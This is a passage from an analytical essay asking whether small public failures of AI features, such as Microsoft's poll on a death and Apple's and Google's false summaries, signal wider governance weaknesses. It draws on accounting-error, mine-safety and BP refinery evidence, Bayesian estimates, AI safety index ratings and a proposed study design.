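Lawmakers could add a modest duty based on volume, much as the Digital Services Act bases its strictest duties on the number of users. For example, the provider of a feature that publishes more than a million artifacts a day might have to check a random 3,000 each month and publish the failure rate. At ten minutes each, the checks would take 500 hours a month. The sample would measure common errors well, but each month it would have only about a 3% chance of including a failure that affects one artifact in 100,000.

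## Whether small failures predict wider governance weaknesses

A monthly sample that measures common errors but almost never contains a severe one would be far more useful if common errors predicted severe ones, as many people assume. Anyone who saw Microsoft's poll about the death of Lilie James could reasonably wonder what else the company was publishing without review.

The argument for treating small failures as a sign of wider weaknesses is that small and large failures share causes. If nobody was responsible for the polls or tested them on sad news before release, other features at the same company probably lack owners and tests too, and some of those could do serious harm. A bad poll would be a sign of weak controls, meaning the tests, approvals, duties and off switches that prevent failures or stop them quickly. Companies with more small failures should then later have more large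 ones.

The opposing view is that small and large failures have separate causes. A company with limited staff may neglect its polls because it assigns its most careful people to its most dangerous systems. A bad poll would then be weak evidence of problems elsewhere in the company.

Even if small failures predict major ones, fixing the small ones may not correct the weakness behind both. A company that responds to a bad poll by fixing only its polls still has no one responsible for its other features.

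This dispute is much older than AI. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who studied industrial accidents, argued from about 50,000 incidents that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor ones and 300 incidents without injury. Safety managers have drawn this as a triangle ever since. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, point out that nobody can check the ratio because Heinrich's data aren't available. They also review later research on whether minor and severe accidents have the same causes, and the findings are mixed. One study found distinct causes, while another, of British railways, found consistent ones.

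### Small errors in company accounts

Company accounts provide some of the best evidence that small errors are a warning. In the United States, an accounting error is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A company that finds a material error in its past accounts has to reissue them. It can correct a smaller error in a later report instead.

In *Immaterial Error Corrections and Financial Reporting Reliability*, Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2021) studied 3,559 corrections, made between October 2008 and December 2015, of errors that managers had classed as immaterial. These errors predicted further errors, both material and immaterial. They also predicted letters from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and later reports of material weaknesses, which are flaws in a company's checks that could let a material error through. Eller College of Management's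 *Immaterial Errors Point to Control Deficiencies* (2021) quotes Choudhary as calling immaterial errors "an equal or better indicator" of potential problems than material ones.

This makes sense because large and small amounts usually go through the same ledgers, software and reviews. Someone who enters a sale in the wrong year could misstate income by a trivial amount or a huge one, depending on the sale.

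Over the same period, however, small corrections rose from 4% to over 10%, while corrections of material errors fell from 3.2% to 1.5%. If more small corrections always meant worse controls, large errors should have increased too. Choudhary and colleagues think the trends are consistent with managers catching problems before they became severe. So a company that corrects more small errors than its competitors may be riskier, even though a rise in small corrections across an industry may mean that controls are improving.

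A less flattering explanation is that managers increasingly called large errors small. Reissuing accounts can cost executives some of their pay and lower the share price. According to the SEC's *Assessing Materiality* (2022), a statement by the regulator's accounting staff, the less prominent type of correction grew from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020. The staff had seen analyses that seemed biased toward finding errors immaterial. Audit Analytics' *Literature Review*, which describes an earlier version of the study by Choudhary and colleagues, also notes that the "immaterial" errors overlapped in size with the material ones. If some of them were in fact large, the study partly shows that large errors predict others of the same kind.

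The order of events can also mislead. *On Controlling for Misstatement Risk* treats the discovery of an error as something that can itself prompt a report of a material weakness. According to Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka in *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?*, auditors often miss these weaknesses until an error is found, partly because they fail to identify which controls to evaluate. A weakness first recorded a year after an error may therefore have existed before it. The error would still be a useful sign of weak controls, but it would not have predicted a new weakness.

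### Deaths in US mines

Yorio and Moore tested Heinrich's triangle on 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. They counted each mine's injuries and near misses in one year and checked whether anyone died there in the next. The mines were active for about eight years on average, and at least one person died in 668 mine-years, or roughly 1 in 300.

The table shows how much one extra event multiplied the odds of a death the following year. The last column adjusts for hours worked and the other types of event.

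| Event in the previous year | Odds ratio, unadjusted | Odds ratio, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Every type of event predicted deaths before the adjustment. Much of this was due to size, since mines with more working hours have more accidents of every kind. Doubling the hours multiplied the odds of a death by about 1.7. After the adjustment, the two middle types were no longer statistically significant predictors of deaths, but disabling injuries and events without injury still were.

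Events that hurt nobody are a better warning of deaths than injuries are, likely because about 75% of these no-injury events were falls of rock from a mine's roof or from the face, the wall where miners dig. Whether such a fall kills someone depends largely on whether anyone is standing underneath. Many ordinary injuries probably have little to do with what kills miners. Yorio and Moore offer this explanation as speculation, because they didn't systematically compare the causes of minor and fatal accidents.

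A death was unlikely even after the strongest warning sign, a permanently disabling injury. If a mine's usual risk of a death in the next year is 1 in 300 (about 0.33%), such an injury raises it to about 2% on the unadjusted figures. One extra near miss raises it only to about 0.36%.

The study also gives no support to a fixed ratio like Heinrich's. Yorio and Moore estimate that about 83 near misses have the same effect as one disabling injury, but they seem to have added the effects of near misses, and odds ratios multiply:

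1.08^25 ≈ 6.8

By this calculation, about 25 near misses would be enough. With the adjusted figures it would be about 16.

The results also depended on how the researchers defined a minor injury. When they grouped mines by total working days lost or restricted, the pattern looked more like a triangle. After adjusting for hours, mines with 1 to 16 such days were no more likely to have a death the next year than mines with none, while those with more than 100 had 2.7 times the odds. But Yorio and Moore chose these groups after trying several on the same data, which makes a neat pattern easier to find. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) also concludes that less severe incidents can predict deaths at a mine the following year, but it isn't independent confirmation because it uses the same government databases.

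Yorio and Moore conclude that mines can reduce deaths by reducing smaller incidents. That goes further than their evidence, because a badly run mine could have many deaths and many smaller incidents without the smaller incidents causing the deaths. Preventing sprained ankles might therefore not save lives, though preventing roof falls certainly should.

### The refinery with improving injury rates

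On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US secretary of state James Baker. Its members and consultants visited all five of BP's American refineries, interviewed staff and managers, surveyed the workforce and examined how the refineries handled dangerous materials.

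BP took its improving injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe, but the panel concluded that this was a mistake. Injury rates mostly reflect personal safety, which concerns things like falls and vehicle accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time. An explosion is a failure of process safety, which depends on things like pressure, corrosion, alarms and equipment maintenance. A company can reduce falls and vehicle accidents while neglecting equipment that prevents explosions, such as relief valves.

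This doesn't necessarily refute the idea that small failures predict large ones, because BP had also had small failures of process safety. Equipment inspections were overdue. Auditors found the same problems repeatedly, which suggested that nobody had fixed the causes. The Texas City refinery had two other fatal incidents in 2004, and the panel thought that BP could have identified many of its problems from incidents at its site in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000. BP tracked some relevant figures but apparently didn't understand or accept what they implied.

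The panel also found that BP had many people working on process safety but no high-ranking leader dedicated to it in the refining business. Staff combined the performance figures for different refineries before they reached senior levels, so managers there could not see which refinery had a problem. BP's system also probably led to underreporting of near misses, so a low count would not have been good evidence of safety.

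The Baker Panel's report is weaker evidence of prediction than the study of mines, because the panel examined one company after a disaster and did not compare it with similar companies that had avoided one. The panel doubted that the deficiencies were limited to BP. If most refineries had overdue inspections and only a few exploded, an overdue inspection would be a reason for concern but a poor predictor of an explosion. The panel also had instructions not to duplicate the official investigation into the accident's causes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which carried out that investigation, did blame organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of BP, and called for new indicators of safety performance.

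### Whether the failures pass through the same controls

The three cases conflict much less if the test is whether the small failure and the large one have to get past the same controls.

| Small failure | Large failure | Same controls? | Does the small one predict the large one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immaterial accounting error | Material accounting error | Mostly | Yes |
| Rock fall that hits nobody | Rock fall that kills someone | Yes | Probably, though weakly for any one fall |
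| Worker's fall at a refinery | Explosion | Mostly not | BP's experience suggests not |
| Overdue equipment inspection | Explosion | Yes | Plausible, but the panel didn't measure it |

When the controls are the same, how bad the result is often depends on luck. The software that attached a poll to the article about Lilie James could equally have attached one asking readers to guess why a child had died by suicide.

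The controls that failed to stop that poll were the rule for choosing articles, the tests before release, the handling of complaints and the ability to remove a poll quickly. Other AI features at the same company may depend on some of these. In a company with a typical division of work, the overlap might look like this:

| Possible later failure | Controls it probably shares with a bad poll |
|---|---|
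| A summary falsely accuses a named person of a crime | Tests before release, complaint handling, off switch |
| A chatbot encourages a user to self-harm | Complaint handling, some of the tests |
| Someone steals the company's most powerful model | Almost none |

A bad poll is therefore a fairly good reason to inspect the company's summaries and captions, but not much reason to doubt its protection against theft. The common-cause claim is strongest for features from the same team and weakens with each control that differs. Some controls may always overlap at the top of a company, though, since a board that never asks who is responsible for anything will leave gaps everywhere.

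The SEC's staff advise companies that the size of an accounting error is only the starting point for judging the weakness behind it, because the same weakness might have let through a much larger error. Microsoft's staff could have applied the same reasoning to the poll. If the software attached polls without checking the articles, the least suitable article on the site was a better guide to the danger than the one readers happened to complain about.

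### How much one failure should change the estimate

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can show how much to infer from a public failure. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of companies with these features have weak controls, and that the chance of a public failure in a given year is 90% for a company with weak controls and 60% for one with sound controls. The 60% figure is high because a feature that publishes 10 million artifacts a day has many chances to fail publicly, even at a careful company.

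Weak controls and a failure: 30% × 90% = 27%

Sound controls and a failure: 70% × 60% = 42%

Chance of weak controls, given a failure: 27 ÷ (27 + 42) ≈ 39%

The failure raises the chance of weak controls from 30% to only 39%, so the company's controls are still more likely to be sound. Public failures are poor evidence of weak controls when companies with sound controls have such failures nearly as often.

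Now suppose that the company promises a fix and the same failure happens again. If this has a 50% chance under weak controls and a 10% chance under sound ones, the estimate changes much more:

Weak controls and a recurrence: 39.1% × 50% ≈ 19.6%

Sound controls and a recurrence: 60.9% × 10% ≈ 6.1%

Chance of weak controls: 19.6 ÷ (19.6 + 6.1) ≈ 76%

Other observations would lead to different estimates:

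| What an outsider sees | Chance of weak controls |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| A year without a public failure | 10% |
| A public failure | 39% |
| A public failure, then a fix that holds | 26% |
| A public failure, then a recurrence after a promised fix | 76% |

A recurrence is so informative because the company already knew what to look for. A company without a feature owner will struggle to find the cause, change the software and confirm that the change worked. A fix that holds lowers the estimate to slightly below its starting point. The low figure for a year without a failure assumes that failures would become public, which is doubtful for summaries that only one person sees.

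The result depends heavily on the 10% chance that a sound company's fix will fail. Some errors are hard to remove, and a model may keep producing false claims despite a competent team's best efforts. If the chance is 30%, a recurrence raises the estimate to only 52%. A recurrence is also much worse if the company had said "we have removed polls from news articles" than if it had said "we are working to improve accuracy".

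Failed repairs are a known problem in accounting. In Mendoza College of Business' *Time is on management's side, study shows*, Imdieke, an accounting researcher and former head of internal audit at a bookseller, describes seeing companies report a material weakness in inventory, say they had fixed it, and restate their accounts a year later because of the same problem. A repair can fail because it targets a person when the system is at fault. Heinrich attributed 88% of accidents to unsafe acts. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, the safety writer Manuele argued that this harmed the profession by directing prevention at workers instead of the system they work in. A company that blames human error for a bad travel guide, as Microsoft did, still has to explain why its process let the error through.

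Evidence of weak controls is also some distance from a forecast of disaster. Suppose that a major failure has a 10% chance each year under weak controls and a 2% chance under sound ones:

| Chance of weak controls | Chance of a major failure this year |
|---|---|
| 30% | 4.4% |
| 39% | 5.1% |
| 76% | 8.1% |

The recurrence nearly doubles the risk, which is a good reason for an inspection, but a major failure this year is still unlikely. If entirely different controls guard against a major failure, the small failure might not change that risk at all.

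### The record of AI companies

These figures suggest looking at how companies respond to a failure more than at whether they have one. The cases with the best public record differ a good deal:

| Company | Repeated failure after a complaint or promise | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No known repeat of the poll | Switched off polls on all news articles |
| Apple | More false news summaries the week after it promised a clearer label | Suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps |
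| TikTok | Absurd descriptions over about four months | Narrowed the feature to product suggestions |
| Google | Much the same false text about two publishers after a formal warning | Withdrew a different tool, in Google Earth, within a day |
| Meta | No known repeat after it removed its image feature | Removed the feature within three days |

None of these cases quite matches the recurrence in the calculation. Apple had promised to label its summaries, not to improve them, and had not yet released the update. Google had received a warning but had not promised a fix. Google's case is probably more worrying, because the publishers had identified the exact false claims, so Google didn't need to find a rare failure among billions of overviews.

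Microsoft's fix was the broadest relative to the failure, because it covered every news article, not only those about deaths. About two months earlier, the company had published its travel guide to Ottawa, which listed a food bank among the attractions. By Microsoft's account, the guide had human review and did not come from a language model, so it may have had little in common with the poll beyond coming from the same company. Someone could still count the two as a repeated failure to check whether content suited its subject.

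Google withdrew its satellite tool in a day but let another feature repeat an accusation after a formal warning. This is some evidence that the quality of governance can vary within a company. The satellite tool may simply have had a more alert owner or louder critics.

Independent ratings could in principle show whether companies with more failures are worse governed overall. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, two of which appear here next to the overall score. An A is worth 4.0.

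| Company | Overall score | Governance and accountability | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Companies with better governance grades mostly have better grades for current harms, as the common-cause claim implies. Z.ai is the clearest exception. But the two grades aren't independent. The same expert could grade a company in several areas, and a scandal might lower all of those grades. The harms grade combines safety benchmark results with other evidence, which as of this edition includes an indicator for major incidents and the company's response to them. Reviewers criticized xAI, for example, because people had used its chatbot Grok to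 make fake nude images, including of minors. A grade that already includes an incident can't be used to test whether governance predicts incidents.

The Future of Life Institute's earlier *AI Safety Index*, from July 2025, avoids this problem for failures that came after it. Google DeepMind scored 1.76, xAI 1.23 and Meta 1.06. Google's and Meta's scores both rose over the following year. Google's Discover headlines misled readers during that year, and Meta withdrew its image feature days after its higher score came out. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern in either direction.

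The index also provides little information about small features. Its governance grade covers a company's legal structure and whistleblower protections, not whether anyone is responsible for captions. It includes companies mainly because they have the most capable models, so Microsoft, Apple and TikTok aren't in it. It rates Google DeepMind rather than Google as a whole, and other parts of the company may run Discover and Search.

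Much of the evidence comes from what companies choose to publish, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey. The indicators include answering the survey and endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The score therefore partly reflects openness and agreement with the institute's concerns.

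One finding does resemble the problem with small features. The reviewers thought it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of executives, and they criticized OpenAI for letting its leaders override its safety advisers. If responsibility is vague for a company's most powerful models, it may well be vague for its headlines too, but this infers a small weakness from a large one. A company could have a clear owner for every caption and still leave the hardest decisions to its chief executive.

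A high rating doesn't rule out grave harm either. Anthropic has the highest score, but *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes a reported link between the company's technology and an American strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know how the system had been used. Nobody has established that the technology contributed to the deaths, so the case is weak evidence about the company's controls, but it illustrates a limit of rating a company by its rules. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence for the index, told Krishan that Anthropic's rules restrict certain uses, not outcomes, so even a fatal mistake by the model might not break them.

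### Volume, attention and companies that look harder

Comparing companies by their public failures would be misleading even with good ratings, largely because some companies publish much more than others. In the earlier calculation, the chance of a public failure was 90% under weak controls and 60% under sound ones. If failures occur independently, those chances correspond to averages of 2.3 and 0.92 public failures a year. The table shows how these figures change if the company publishes a tenth as much or ten times as much.

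| Volume | Chance of a failure, weak controls | Chance of a failure, sound controls | Chance of weak controls after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 21% | 9% | 50% |
| As before | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Ten times | Nearly 100% | 99.99% | 30% |

At ten times the volume, every company eventually has a public failure, so learning that one has happened is not evidence about its controls. The number of failures would still be informative, because a company of that size should have about 23 a year with weak controls and nine with sound ones. But an outsider can't make that comparison without knowing the volume, which companies seldom publish. Yorio and Moore had the equivalent figure for mines, and adjusting for it removed most of the apparent effect.

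Press attention also makes famous companies look worse, and it affects how quickly they fix failures. Microsoft took its poll down after the Guardian contacted it, and a small publisher with the same complaint might have waited longer. A quick withdrawal may therefore show that a company is well run, or only that the complainant was powerful.

Companies that look harder also find more, which is why Bloomberg's public corrections to its summaries were partly a good sign. Suppose that one company has 50 failures and finds 80% of them, while another has 200 and finds 10%:

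50 × 80% = 40 reported failures

200 × 10% = 20 reported failures

The first company has a quarter as many failures and reports twice as many.

A scandal can also prompt a company to look for other problems. Suppose an embarrassing poll leads to a review of every AI feature, and the review finds ten more. In the records, a small failure would come before a cluster of others and seem to predict them. The company would be safer than before, because it would know about problems it had previously missed.

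### A study that could settle the question

Yorio and Moore could do their study because American mines have to report certain dangerous events even when nobody gets hurt. These include unplanned roof falls, fires that burn for more than 30 minutes and workers trapped for at least 30 minutes. Mines also report hours worked, and the government's records include mines where nothing went wrong. Databases of AI incidents don't record how much output each AI feature produced, and they leave out features that had no incidents, so a researcher can't use them to repeat the study.

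A better study would follow a few hundred AI features for several years. Each year, outside reviewers would read a probability sample of every feature's outputs and apply the same definition of failure. Measuring small failures this way, instead of by complaints or press reports, would keep a company from looking worse because it is famous or searches harder for its own mistakes. The researchers would also record how many views each feature received, whether it had an owner, and whether earlier repairs still worked.

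A separate group would record major failures over the following year, both in those features and in the company's other AI systems. Before seeing any results, it would have to define a major failure and decide which controls each system shared with the small features. Otherwise the researchers could adjust the categories until a triangle appeared. The possible results would support different views:

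| Result, after adjusting for volume | View it supports |
|---|---|
| Small failures predict major ones throughout the company | Broad common causes |
| Small failures predict major ones only where systems share controls | Common causes limited to shared controls |
| Small failures don't predict major ones | Separate causes |

The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose that 5% of features with few small failures have a major failure the following year, compared with 10% of features with many. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers need about 430 feature-years in each group:

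7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 430

Following 300 features for three years gives 900 feature-years, which is just about enough. In practice, somewhat more would be needed, because a feature that fails one year is likely to fail again the next. If major failures were ten times rarer, the researchers would need roughly ten times as many features.

Reading 1,000 artifacts per feature each year would take about 1,670 hours at 20 seconds each, or 50,000 hours if each one needs a ten-minute check against its source. At $15 an hour, that would cost between $25,000 and $750,000 a year. A large technology company could easily afford the higher amount, but a university department might not.

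This study would show whether small failures predict major ones, but not whether fixing the causes of small failures prevents major ones. A company with 300 features could test that by choosing half of them at random and giving each an owner, a weekly sample to read and a working off switch. The other half would get the same treatment a year or two later. If small and major failures both became rarer in the first half, they would probably share causes that an owner can remove. If only small failures became rarer, the view that the two have separate causes would be more plausible. Outside reviewers would have to count failures in both halves, because the new owners would find more by looking.

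Getting the data is the hardest part. A company that suspects its controls are weak has little reason to volunteer, and a study of volunteers might contain too few badly run features to compare. Mandatory reporting could help. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), in October 2026 the US government's AI task force gave one official the job of establishing incident reporting mechanisms. To be useful for this purpose, the reports would have to include near misses, the number of artifacts each feature published, and features with nothing to report.
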